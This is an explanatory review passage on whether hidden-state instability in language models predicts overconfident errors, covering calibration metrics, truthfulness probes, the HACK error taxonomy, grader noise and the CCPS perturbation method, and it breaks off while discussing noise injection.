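# Whether Instability in a Language Model's Hidden States Predicts Its Overconfident Errors

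## Hidden states, confidence and the instability hypothesis

A large language model writes wrong answers as fluently as right ones, so a reader who sees only the text often cannot tell them apart. Researchers who can run the model themselves can also record its hidden states, the long vectors that carry intermediate results from one stage of the computation to the next. Several research groups have proposed that the hidden states behind wrong answers are less stable than those behind right ones. Some mean that a small disturbance changes the answer more easily. Others mean that the vectors shift more from stage to stage, or vary more when the model answers the same question again. If the proposal holds, instability could warn of errors, and the warning would be most useful for high-confidence errors, which ordinary signals of doubt miss.

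### From a prompt to an answer

The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector for each one. As Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues explain in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), these vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to them. Within a layer, an attention block collects information from the vectors of earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then transforms each token's vector on its own. For a single token this gives

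h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

where h(l) is the hidden state after layer l, a(l) is the output of the attention block and m(l) is the output of the feed-forward network. The hidden state is therefore a running total, which is why it makes sense to compare its value at one layer with its value at the next. Meta's LLAMA2-7b, for instance, has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state of the final token by a large matrix and obtains one score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

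p(k) = exp(z(k)) / Σⱼ exp(z(j))

The model picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. It can pick the most probable token (greedy decoding) or draw one at random from the distribution (sampling). A twenty-token answer therefore produces twenty hidden states at every layer, and researchers have to choose which tokens and layers to study.

Take the prompt "Barack Obama was born in the city of". Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, summarise earlier work on how a model completes such a sentence. The early layers enrich the hidden states of the name with attributes of the person, the attention blocks of the middle layers carry this information to the last token, and the upper layers extract the city. Suppose that only three completions are in play, each a single token, with logits of 5 for Honolulu, 3 for Chicago and 1 for Boston.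 Softmax gives them 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. The gap of 2 between the first and second logit is the logit margin. A common summary of how widely the probabilities spread is the output entropy,

H = −Σₖ p(k) log p(k)

which here comes to 0.44 (with natural logarithms). It would be 1.10 if the three cities had equal probabilities, and zero if one of them had all of it.

### Confidence, calibration and ranking

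*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) uses "confidence" to mean the probability of being correct that a model attaches to a prediction. Language models have no single agreed measure of it. *InternalInspector I²* (Beigi, Shen and colleagues, 2024) groups the methods for measuring it into four types: reading it off the output probabilities or their entropy, checking whether several answers to the same question agree, asking the model to judge its own answer, and training a classifier on the model's internal states. These methods can disagree about the same answer, so whether a model counts as confident depends on which one a study uses.

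A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its record. Out of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, as Guo and colleagues put it, 80 should be correct. They found that a 110-layer image classifier had an average confidence well above its accuracy, while an older design with 5 layers kept the two close together, so the problem is older than today's language models. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts n predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin Bₘ, and averages the gaps in proportion to the number of predictions in the bin:

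ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability*, use ten bins, a common choice. They also report the Brier score, which needs no bins. It is the mean squared distance between the confidence pₖ in an answer and the outcome oₖ, where oₖ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

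Brier score = (1/N) Σₖ (pₖ − oₖ)²

Lower is better for both, but neither directly measures how well a score picks out the wrong answers. Most studies measure that with the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. When confidence is the signal under test, the risk score is one minus the confidence.

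Three imaginary models, each of which answers 70% of questions correctly, show how far these measures can come apart.

| Confidence the model attaches to its answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% to every answer | 20 points | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 70% to every answer | 0 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| 99% to correct answers, 95% to wrong ones | 27.8 points | 0.27 | 1.0 |

The second model is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help a user decide which answers to check. The third is badly overconfident, but a user could find every error from the small difference between 99% and 95%. A method that lowers ECE may therefore not improve error detection, and a score that detects errors well may be useless as a probability. AUROC also does not account for how common errors are. When only a few answers in a hundred are wrong, a score with an AUROC of 0.9 can still raise mostly false alarms.

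Most papers in this literature study hallucination, which usually means a fluent answer that is factually wrong or unsupported. *What are Models Thinking about?* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also counts text that strays from the user's instructions or contradicts itself. Beigi and colleagues describe hallucinations as high-confidence inaccuracies, making confidence part of the definition, whereas other authors count every wrong answer. An overconfident error is a wrong answer to which the model gives high confidence, by a stated measure and threshold, so evidence about errors in general may not apply to it.

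### The hypothesis and its rival

The intuition behind the instability hypothesis is that if a model knows an answer, in the sense that training stored the fact and the model can retrieve it, the answer should stay the same when the hidden state is somewhat disturbed. If the model is guessing, several candidates should have nearly equal scores, so a slight disturbance can change which one ranks highest. At the last layer, each token has a region of the vector space where its logit is the highest. Under the hypothesis, the hidden states for known answers lie deep inside these regions, and those for guesses lie near a border.

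In their version of the instability hypothesis, Khanmohammadi and colleagues expect the final hidden states behind high-confidence answers to withstand targeted perturbations better. This links stability to confidence, but catching overconfident errors also requires stability to track correctness in the cases where confidence does not. If stable states accompany confident answers whether they are right or wrong, an instability measure repeats information already in the output probabilities. This risk is greatest at the last layer, where the distance to the decision boundary depends directly on the logit margin.

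Cheang and colleagues set out the rival expectation that a firmly learned wrong association may be as stable as a fact. For example, Obama's name often appears near Chicago in training text, so a model may answer "Chicago" both when asked where he studied, which is correct, and when asked where he was born, which is false. The model produces both answers by the same process, so the error is not a guess and need not be unstable. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations* (2024) describes a similar error, in which the model associates the subject of the question more strongly with the wrong answer than with the true one. It also reports that hallucinations often show logit patterns like those of factual answers.

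To test the idea, Cheang and colleagues ran 12,293 factual prompts through LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3. For each wrong answer, they blocked the attention that carries information from the subject to later tokens and measured how far the output distribution moved. If it moved more than the average for correct answers, they classed the error as associated, meaning that it drew on what the model had stored about the subject. They classed the rest as unassociated. In LLaMA-3-8B, the subject's hidden-state vectors had nearly the same length in associated errors as in correct answers. In unassociated errors they were shorter, by about 5% in the middle layers.

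Cheang and colleagues also corrupted the hidden states directly, layer by layer, and the result complicates the instability hypothesis. The output changed a lot for correct answers and associated errors, but much less for unassociated errors. Under this disturbance, known answers were more fragile than guesses, the reverse of what the simple intuition predicts. This is probably because corrupting the subject's hidden state destroys information that a known answer depends on and a guess does not. A small disturbance leaves that information in place and tests only how far the hidden state can shift before the answer changes. The claim that known answers resist disturbance therefore needs to specify the kind of disturbance and its strength.

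The mix of errors also affects how well a signal appears to work. Of the 8,787 wrong answers from LLaMA-3-8B, 1,406 (16%) were associated errors, so a signal that missed all of them could still catch 84% of the errors. The mix varies with the popularity of the subject, measured by Wikipedia page views. For the least popular subjects, 94% of all answers were unassociated errors and 1% were associated errors. For the most popular, the figures were 34% and 14%.

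Cheang and colleagues classified associated errors by their dependence on the subject, not by confidence, so associated errors are not the same as overconfident ones. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) showed that models can hallucinate with high certainty even when they have the correct knowledge. *HACK* (2025) found that between 9% and 43% of hallucinations that occur despite such knowledge came with high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty. These findings are consistent with both hypotheses. A confident error might still depend on a hidden state that a small perturbation would change, especially if the model also stores the right answer. Instability would then reveal a weakness that the probabilities don't show. Or the state might be just as stable as the probabilities suggest.

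### Instability measures and plain probes

An instability measure scores how much a hidden state, or the answer read from it, changes. Researchers have built three kinds. Perturbation measures show how the output changes when researchers shift a hidden state in some direction. Measures of change across layers or tokens track how much the hidden state moves within a single answer. Measures of spread compare the hidden states of several answers the model gives to the same question.

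A plain probe is a small classifier that learns from labelled examples to predict whether an answer is correct from the raw hidden state, without computing instability. Beigi and colleagues built a more elaborate one that reads the hidden states, attention outputs and feed-forward outputs of all layers at once. The hypothesis fixes the direction of an instability measure in advance (more change means more risk), so the measure can turn out to be wrong. A probe can instead use whatever separates correct from incorrect answers in its training data, which may be truth, topic or the phrasing of the examples. For this reason, Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, warn that a probe's high score does not by itself establish the role of the representation it reads.

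Some methods combine instability with other signals. The classifier of Khanmohammadi and colleagues receives 75 features per token. Many of these describe the effect of perturbations, but others are the original probabilities, entropy and margin, so the classifier's accuracy cannot be attributed to instability alone.

Beigi and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to expect a model's internal states to help predict whether its answer is correct. Suppose these states hold at least Δ more information about the right answer than the written answer does. Suppose also that knowing the written answer and whether it is correct leaves at most ε of uncertainty about the right answer. The internal states then carry at least Δ − ε of information about correctness beyond what the question and written answer provide. For a true-or-false question, ε is zero, because if "true" is wrong, the answer must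 be "false". For an open question, learning that an answer is wrong eliminates only one candidate among many, so ε can easily exceed Δ, which makes the bound uninformative. The bound also compares internal states only with the text of the answer, so it doesn't show whether they add anything to token probabilities, and it gives no reason to single out their instability.

Researchers began with plain probes, which are classifiers trained on a model's hidden states. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) introduced one called SAPLMA (Statement Accuracy Prediction based on Language Model Activations). They fed 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, such as cities, animals and chemical elements, to two models of about seven billion parameters and recorded the hidden states at five layers. They then trained a small neural network to tell true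 from false on five topics and tested it on the sixth. At the best layer, its accuracy averaged 71% for OPT-6.7b and 83% for LLAMA2-7b, where chance is 50%. When they instead asked OPT-6.7b whether statements were true, with a few worked examples in the prompt, its accuracy was about 54%.

Azaria and Mitchell also argued that a sentence's probability is a poor guide to its truth, because it depends heavily on the sentence's length and how common its words are. OPT-6.7b gave "The Earth is flat" a probability more than ten thousand times that of "The world is round and rotates", while the SAPLMA classifier scored the first 0.03 and the second 0.62 for truthfulness. This is a fair criticism of raw sentence probability, but that is a weak baseline. Most of the evidence concerns statements that the model read, and the results were worse on text it had written itself. On 245 such statements, accuracy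 was between 56% and 64% depending on the layer, and reached at most 71% after Azaria and Mitchell adjusted the decision threshold on part of the data. They also noted that it may be more useful to detect whether a model is sure or unsure, which their labels do not cover.

*Truth is Universal* (2024) reports that the SAPLMA classifier was trained only on affirmative statements, and that other researchers concluded it had learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training data but not beyond it. The method is still used, however. *LUMOS* (2026) applies it to multiple-choice questions, scoring each option from the hidden state at its last token and taking the highest-scoring option as the model's choice.

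After the first probes, researchers began to measure consistency inside the model. Li and colleagues trace a line from SAPLMA to INSIDE, a 2024 method that compares the hidden representations of repeated answers to one question, and to DRIFT, a 2026 method that uses inconsistency among internal representations to assess factuality. The idea came from an older check that samples several answers and treats disagreement between them as a sign of unreliability. Khanmohammadi and colleagues note that generating many answers takes a lot of computation, and that perturbing the hidden states of a single answer might capture the same kind of stability with less.

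## Deciding which errors count as overconfident

Before testing whether instability predicts errors, researchers have to decide which errors to count. They can count every wrong answer, count only the wrong answers given with high confidence, or measure the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. The choice matters because an instability measure can predict one of these outcomes well and fail to predict another.

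### Choosing the outcome

Suppose that a model answers 1,000 questions, 600 of them confidently:

| | Correct | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 540 | 60 | 600 |
| Unconfident | 160 | 240 | 400 |
| All answers | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

A detector that flags every unconfident answer catches 240 of the 300 errors (80%) and wrongly flags 160 of the 700 correct answers (23%). Its AUROC is about 0.79, because the AUROC of a detector that gives only two scores is the average of the share of errors it flags and the share of correct answers it doesn't flag. But it catches none of the 60 overconfident errors. Among the 600 confident answers, its AUROC is 0.5 because it gives them all the same score.

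A detector that flagged only those 60 errors would catch exactly the ones that the model's confidence misses, but its AUROC over all 1,000 answers would be only 0.60. A study that scores detectors on errors in general would therefore rank it well below a detector that just repeats the model's confidence.

Measuring overconfidence as the gap between average confidence and accuracy can give yet another result. This gap applies to a group of answers, since a single answer is either right or wrong. Suppose the model's average confidence is 95% on the confident answers, which are 90% accurate, and 60% on the unconfident ones, which are 40% accurate. The gaps are then 5 and 20 points, so by this measure the model is more overconfident on its unconfident answers. Lowering its average confidence in those answers from 60% to 40% would cut the ECE from 11 points to 3 without identifying any of the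 60 confident errors.

To find out whether a measure catches overconfident errors, a tester has to look only at the confident answers and check whether the wrong ones get higher risk scores than the correct ones. This takes a lot of data, because even with 60 errors and 540 correct answers, a useless measure could get an AUROC between about 0.42 and 0.58 by chance.

The tester also needs a rule for what counts as confident. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) separates semantic illusions, confabulations and expressed uncertainty, and counts an answer as confident if it does not explicitly express uncertainty. Under that rule, an unhedged answer is confident even if the model gave it a low probability. Other researchers set a threshold on a numerical score.

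### The HACK framework

Simhi and colleagues took the numerical approach in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*. To exclude cases where a model had learned the wrong answer, they looked for questions that it normally answered correctly but got wrong after a small change to the prompt. One of their prompts imitated a child asking for help with a school project. Another told a story about two students, Alice and Bob, and contained deliberate spelling mistakes. Between 10% and 40% of the resulting errors exceeded the threshold for high certainty. Their follow-up, *HACK*, classifies errors by whether the model knows the answer and how certain it is.

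The researchers tested each model's knowledge separately, using about 24,000 questions from TriviaQA and 23,000 from Natural Questions, two collections of factual questions with short reference answers. Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Gemma-2-9B each answered every question six times, once by greedy decoding and five times by sampling. If all six answers matched the reference exactly, the model counted as knowing the answer. If none did, it counted as not knowing. Llama counted as knowing 66% of the TriviaQA answers and 31% of the Natural Questions answers. The researchers excluded the questions that fell in between, which were fewer than 6% of the total.

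This tests what a model can readily retrieve. As *HACK* acknowledges, a model may encode a fact and still consistently fail to state it, so some answers classed as unknown may be stored in the model. The classification was fairly robust to changes in the sampling, the answer length and the worked examples in the prompt, with pairs of versions agreeing on about 93% of questions on average. Removing all the worked examples lowered agreement to about 80%.

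The researchers then made the models fail on some questions they had previously answered correctly. They put a new opening before each question, such as an instruction to be truthful, a persona or an ordinary request for help. The models then got 4% to 14% of these questions wrong, depending on the model, dataset and opening. Llama, for example, had given the polar bear as the national animal of Greenland, but switched to the Arctic fox after an instruction to be truthful and accurate. The models mostly failed on different questions. The similarity between two models' sets of errors was only 0.09 to 0.16, where 1 means identical, so a list of errors from one model is of little use for testing another.

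*HACK* measures certainty in three ways:

- **Probability:** the probability of the first token of the answer, after skipping filler such as "The answer is".
- **Probability difference:** the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely first tokens.
- **Semantic entropy:** how widely the meanings of repeated answers vary. The researchers sampled ten answers at a temperature of 1 and used a second model to group those with the same meaning. Low entropy means high certainty.

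For each score C, they chose the threshold that made the fewest mistakes when it treated certain answers as correct and uncertain ones as wrong:

T* = argminₜ [ number of errors with C > t + number of correct answers with C < t ]

Combining the two tests gives four types of error:

| | High certainty | Low certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Model knows the answer | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
| Model does not know the answer | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

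Certainty misalignment and uninformed guesses are both overconfident errors, but the framework counts only certainty misalignment. It leaves out confident errors that the model makes under every wording, which may include some of the associated errors that Cheang and colleagues described.

To check the knowledge labels, the researchers used activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's activations while it writes an answer. They averaged the activations behind correct answers (F) and behind errors (H), and shifted each new activation vector v in the direction of the difference:

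v′ = v + α(F − H)

They applied this to 48 attention heads, the parallel units that make up attention blocks, with α set to 5. Steering adds no outside facts, so it should help mainly where the model already has the answer. *HACK* gives headline figures of up to 22% of errors removed where the model had the knowledge and under 8% where it did not. The difference was sometimes smaller, as for Gemma on Natural Questions with the Alice and Bob story, where the figures were 7.3% and 4.9%. These results support the distinction between the two groups, but steering left most errors uncorrected even where the model had the knowledge, so it cannot confirm the label of an individual error.

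### How many errors are confident

*HACK* reports that highly certain errors make up 9% to 43% of errors, counting only errors on questions that the model had answered correctly six times out of six. The range covers three base models, their instruction-tuned versions (trained further to follow requests) and both datasets. The results for Mistral, averaged over seven groups of everyday prompts, show how much the share depends on the measure and the dataset.

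| Certainty measure | Base, TriviaQA | Base, Natural Questions | Instruction-tuned, TriviaQA | Instruction-tuned, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 17.6% | 39.6% | 22.4% | 28.7% |
| Probability difference | 18.1% | 42.1% | 21.8% | 27.2% |
| Semantic entropy | 11.2% | 20.0% | 22.8% | 31.2% |

For the base model on Natural Questions, switching from probability difference to semantic entropy cuts the share by more than half. Simhi and colleagues also found more high-certainty errors when they sampled answers for semantic entropy at a temperature of 0.5 instead of 1, because a lower temperature makes the samples more alike.

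The threshold also depends on the mix of answers used to set it. In one experiment by Simhi and colleagues, Llama gave 17,180 correct answers and 643 wrong ones on TriviaQA. With so few wrong answers, a lower threshold can misclassify fewer answers overall because it accepts more correct ones, even if it also accepts many errors. The researchers found that more errors counted as certain with such thresholds, so they used equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, which gave a stricter threshold and fewer certain errors.

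Even the stricter threshold is relative to the model. One of the high-certainty errors that Simhi and colleagues list had a probability of only 0.31, which few users would call confident. A fixed cut-off could exclude such errors, but probabilities run higher in some models than in others. About 20% of the base Mistral model's errors had a probability of 0.5 or more in one setting, while about 20% of the instruction-tuned model's errors had 0.9 or more. A study that set the cut-off at 0.9 would find many more overconfident errors in the tuned model, partly because tuning had raised its probabilities in general.

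The high-certainty errors in *HACK* do not seem to be random noise around the threshold. When the researchers changed the prompt, the sets of these errors overlapped more than random sets of errors of the same size. For the base Mistral model on Natural Questions, the overlap was 41% when certainty was measured by probability, against 14% for random sets. Some of this overlap reflects a general tendency to repeat errors, since the least certain errors also recurred more often than by chance, though less often than the most certain ones.

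In the published version of their earlier paper, Simhi and colleagues define the phenomenon as a confident error that appears when a trivial change to the prompt replaces a consistently correct answer. Every error in the set is therefore sensitive to wording. An instability measure might detect such errors more easily than a confident error that the model repeats however the question is worded.

*HACK* also compared ways of reducing errors by the share of certainty-misaligned errors that each prevented. On Natural Questions, averaged over models, special prompts did worst. Declining to answer when certainty was low worked well on errors in general but much less well on certainty-misaligned ones. Much of that drop follows from the definition, because those errors were selected using certainty scores. A plain probe on the 15th layer did almost as well on certainty-misaligned errors as on others.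 The best method was a probe trained on data enriched to contain 65% certainty-misaligned errors, but it beat existing methods by only 1% to 5%. These results are evidence that hidden states help identify confident errors, but not that instability in those states does.

### When the grader is wrong

All of these counts depend on a grader that decides which answers are correct. Exact matching compares the model's answer with a reference and rejects anything worded differently. It also rejects correct answers that are missing from the answer key. In a table of six high-certainty errors from Simhi and colleagues, two are arguably correct answers. One model answered "species richness" when asked for the measure of the number of species in an area. The key has "biodiversity", but species richness is the standard term for that number. Another model gave Molly Parker as the actress who played the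 mother in *Lost in Space*. The key has June Lockhart, from the 1960s series, but Parker played the role in the 2018 remake.

The researchers knew that exact matching was too strict, so in both papers they removed apparent errors that were synonyms of the reference, differed from it by a couple of letters or shared most of its word stems. These filters removed between 10% and 45% of the apparent errors. For *HACK*, they also read 40 of the answers that exact matching had marked wrong in the knowledge test and found one that was essentially correct, but a sample this small can't rule out a true rate of up to about 13%.

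A low rate of false labels can distort a study of overconfident errors. Suppose the grader in the example of 1,000 answers marks 5% of correct answers as wrong, regardless of the model's confidence. Unconfident errors increase only from 240 to 248, but confident errors increase from 60 to 87, and almost a third of those 87 are actually correct answers. A detector that perfectly identified the 60 real errors would appear to miss the other 27. Its AUROC among confident answers would fall from 1.0 to 0.84, while a useless detector's would stay at 0.5.

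More flexible graders reduce some of these mistakes but introduce others. ROUGE scores an answer by the words it shares with the reference. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that such measures take little compute but often miss answers that express the same meaning in different words. A second language model acting as judge handles paraphrase better but has its own biases. *DRIFT* (2026) rejects string matching as unreliable and instead gives GPT-4o the question, the reference and the model's answer to judge. A judge that relies on the reference can still mark the answer "Molly Parker" wrong.

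In *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, Ilia and Aziz (2026) surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in text generation. Of the 61 that used automated grading, only 14 compared it with human judgement. Ilia and Aziz then had people grade answers from four models to 300 questions and used those grades to test seven measures of uncertainty. For Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, the best measure had an AUROC of 0.92 under human grading. Its AUROC fell by an average of 0.11 under the automated graders that agreed well with people, and by 0.22 under those of middling quality.

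Poor graders could reverse a ranking. With Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, the measure that ranked first under human grading fell to an average position of 6.3 out of seven under the worst group of graders. The measure that ranked last rose to 1.3, and its AUROC went from 0.67 to about 0.96. Ilia and Aziz had only 100 graded answers for each combination of model and question set, so the exact figures are uncertain, but they saw similar patterns when they resampled the data.

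Whether false labels change a ranking depends on where they fall. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, show that if a grader flips each label at random with probability p, the AUROC becomes

AUROC(noisy) = AUROC · (1 − 2p) + p

This holds when correct and wrong answers are equally common. With p = 0.1, an AUROC of 0.85 falls to 0.78. The AUROC of every useful measure moves towards 0.5, but the measures keep the same ranking in a large sample. If the grader instead makes mistakes on particular kinds of answer, some measures lose more than others. Answer length is one source of such bias. Ilia and Aziz cite earlier work in which it affected both the graders and the uncertainty measures, so a measure can look accurate because it shares the grader's bias.

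The same problem affects published comparisons of hallucination detectors. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that detectors that score well when answers are graded with ROUGE often score much worse when a language model grades them, and that the model's grades were closer to human grades. For Mistral, the correlation between the detectors' AUROCs under the two grading methods was only 0.55.

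Researchers can favour a method, deliberately or not, by their choice of grader. Ielanskyi and colleagues picked the grader that gave each method its best result and counted how often the method ranked in the top three. For EigenScore, which measures the spread of hidden states across sampled answers, the share rose from 12.5% to 25%. For the lowest token probability in the answer, it rose from 12.5% to 50%. They recommend averaging the AUROC over several judges and instructions. In their tests, using four judges instead of one roughly halved the variation. Averaging doesn't remove a mistake that all the judges share, such as relying on an incomplete answer key, so a study of overconfident errors also needs people to read the confident answers that its grader marked wrong.

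## Measuring how a perturbation of the hidden state changes the answer

A direct way to test whether an answer is stable is to disturb the computation that produces it and record what changes. Some researchers perturb the final hidden state, just before the model picks a token, while others add noise inside earlier layers or change the prompt and follow the effect through the whole network. The depth matters because a perturbation at the last layer affects the answer only through the output scores, whereas an earlier one also tests how the remaining layers process the altered state.

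### How CCPS pushes the final hidden state

Khanmohammadi and colleagues call their method CCPS. The model first answers the question as usual. For each token t in the answer, CCPS takes the final hidden state h₀ that produced it and computes the token's negative log-likelihood:

L = −log p(t | h₀)

This is near zero when the model was almost sure of the token, and it grows as the probability falls. The gradient of L with respect to h₀, written J, is a vector that points in the direction in which the token loses probability fastest. CCPS divides J by its length to get a unit vector d, and then moves the hidden state along d in five equal steps:

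hₛ = h₀ + 4s·d, for s = 1, 2, 3, 4, 5

The longest push has a length of 20. At each step, CCPS feeds the shifted state through the output layer and records the new logits. The other layers do not run again, which keeps the cost low. CCPS then calculates 75 features for the token:

| Group | Features | What they describe |
|---|---|---|
| Original state | 12 | Probability, entropy, logit margin and similar values before any push |
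| Overall effect | 3 | Length of the gradient, size of push needed to flip the token, total loss of log-probability |
| Shifted states | 32 | Eight values, such as probability, entropy and margin, after the pushes |
| Comparisons | 28 | Seven measures of the difference between the original and shifted states |

The last two groups contain four summaries of each value over the five steps: the minimum, maximum, mean and standard deviation. The comparisons include the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the shifted probabilities q have moved from the original probabilities p:

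KL = Σₖ p(k) log [p(k) / q(k)]

Another comparison measures the distance between the original and shifted hidden states. That distance is 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 by construction for nearly every token, so its four summaries carry no information about the answer.

A small neural network converts the features into a probability that the whole answer is correct. For multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single letter, this network has only 9,542 adjustable numbers. It first learns to place correct and wrong answers in separate regions, and then to classify them. For longer answers, a slightly larger network combines the features of successive tokens. Both networks learn from labelled answers to more than 18,000 questions. Like a plain probe, CCPS learns how to weigh its inputs and has no built-in rule that more change means more risk.

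### Flip distance and the logit margin

The push needed to flip a token looks like a pure measure of stability, but at the last layer it depends closely on the logit margin. The following example illustrates this and does not come from the paper. Suppose that a model chooses between two tokens and that its output layer is linear. Each token has a fixed output vector, w₁ or w₂, and its logit is the dot product of that vector with the hidden state h. The margin is then

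m = (w₁ − w₂)·h

and the model gives token 1 a probability of p₁ = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵐ). The gradient of the negative log-likelihood works out as

J = −(1 − p₁)(w₁ − w₂)

The steepest way to make token 1 less likely is therefore to move against the difference between the two output vectors. A push of length ε in that direction lowers the margin by ε‖w₁ − w₂‖, where the double bars denote length. The answer flips when the margin reaches zero:

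ε(flip) = m / ‖w₁ − w₂‖

Take two answers that both have a margin of 3, but whose competing tokens have output vectors at different distances from each other.

| | Vectors 0.5 apart | Vectors 1.5 apart |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the chosen token | 95% | 95% |
| Push needed to flip it | 6 | 2 |
| Margin after a push of 4 | 1 | −3 |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence after a push of 4 | 0.17 | 2.72 |

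The second answer is more fragile by every measure of stability in the table, although the model is equally confident in both. This difference comes only from the distance between the output vectors of the two competing tokens, which is the same whatever the question. The flip distance is therefore the margin rescaled by a factor that depends only on which two tokens compete. In a multiple-choice test with four options, the competing letters can form only six pairs, so this factor can take only six values.

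A real vocabulary has many thousands of tokens, and the gradient becomes

J = Σₖ pₖwₖ − wₜ

where wₜ is the output vector of the chosen token. The direction of the push still depends only on the original probabilities and the fixed output vectors. The same vectors determine how much each logit changes, so anyone with the original logits and the output layer could calculate the result of every push. The pushes re-describe the model's output scores without adding a new observation. (If the model normalises the hidden state between the push and the output layer, the relation to the margin is less simple, but the result still depends only on the last layer.)

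The flip distance can still be useful as a new description. Two spellings of the same answer may split the probability between them, which makes the margin small even though the model isn't uncertain about the answer. If their output vectors are close together, the flip distance will be larger than the margin alone suggests. The flip distance might also be easier for a small classifier to use than a list of more than 100,000 logits. But any such advantage would come from the geometry of the output layer, so it would not be evidence that known answers have more stable hidden states.

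### Results on exam questions

Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested CCPS on four instruction-tuned models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They trained the classifiers on other question sets, then tested them on MMLU, which has 14,042 exam questions in 57 subjects, and on the harder MMLU-Pro. The strongest competitors were LitCab, which trains an extra layer to adjust the model's logits, and Calibration Tuning, which trains the model to predict whether its own answer is correct. The table gives AUROC, with ECE in percentage points in brackets.

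| MMLU format | Model | LitCab | Calibration Tuning | CCPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.771 (10.9) | 0.628 (10.7) | 0.771 (6.5) |
| Multiple choice | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.653 (45.6) | 0.648 (12.1) | 0.816 (6.3) |
| Multiple choice | Mistral-Small-24B | 0.782 (13.5) | 0.565 (8.2) | 0.833 (5.8) |
| Multiple choice | Qwen2.5-32B | 0.672 (43.2) | 0.516 (45.2) | 0.828 (6.3) |
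| Open-ended | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.660 (8.8) | 0.709 (8.8) | 0.693 (8.0) |
| Open-ended | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.625 (34.4) | 0.693 (9.4) | 0.666 (6.7) |
| Open-ended | Mistral-Small-24B | 0.664 (11.2) | 0.682 (10.8) | 0.714 (6.8) |
| Open-ended | Qwen2.5-32B | 0.623 (28.4) | 0.563 (22.9) | 0.664 (8.7) |

CCPS had the lowest ECE in every row, but it did not always rank answers best. On multiple-choice questions with Llama, it only matched LitCab. On open-ended questions, Calibration Tuning had a higher AUROC for both Llama and the smaller Qwen model. These gaps of 0.016 and 0.027 are small compared with the standard deviation across subjects, which was about 0.07 to 0.08.

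On MMLU-Pro, CCPS led on both measures for all four models, with AUROCs from 0.679 to 0.778 and an ECE of about 4.5 points. It achieved this calibration even though the questions were much harder than those used for training. Llama had answered 68% of the multiple-choice training questions correctly but only 34% of MMLU-Pro, so a classifier that always predicted Llama's training success rate would have been about 33 points too confident. The researchers averaged their results over subjects, so CCPS couldn't gain AUROC by giving low scores to every answer in a hard subject.

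The choice of competing methods limits what we can conclude about instability from these results. None of those methods was simply the answer's original probability, entropy or margin. Khanmohammadi and colleagues did include three versions of SAPLMA, a plain probe, that read different layers, but all three had AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.51 in every test. Azaria and Mitchell had found that this kind of probe performed well above chance, so these low scores probably reflect a problem with training the probes or transferring them to new questions. They are weak evidence that unperturbed hidden states contain nothing useful.

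The researchers used SHAP, which divides credit for a prediction among its inputs, to see which features the classifier relied on. The entropy of the unperturbed output was consistently important, and higher entropy made the classifier less likely to predict that the answer was correct. Many other highly ranked features came from the perturbed states. A large margin after the perturbation and a large flip distance both made the classifier more likely to predict a correct answer. Khanmohammadi and colleagues say this confirms that the response to perturbation provides a critical signal. But the margins before and after a perturbation are closely related, and SHAP can divide credit between related features even when either one would be enough. The paper reports no classifier trained on the 12 original features alone, which would be needed to measure how much the perturbations add beyond output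 probabilities.

### Adding noise inside the network

A perturbation at an earlier layer passes through further attention and feed-forward blocks, so its effect can't be calculated directly from the original logits. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection*, added random noise at earlier layers to measure how much a model's answers vary.

Their reasoning starts from two sources of uncertainty. A question may allow several reasonable continuations, and ordinary sampling reflects this. But the model itself is also uncertain, because it learned from a finite amount of text and slightly different parameters might have explained that text about as well. In principle, one should average the predictions of all such models:

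p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, ω) p(ω | D) dω

Here x is the question, y the answer, D the training data and ω a possible set of parameters. Nobody can compute this integral for a large language model, so Liu and colleagues instead made small random changes to the trained parameters. They changed only the bias terms (constants added to the activations) in some feed-forward blocks. Adding noise to the activations has about the same effect and lets the model generate several differently perturbed answers in parallel.

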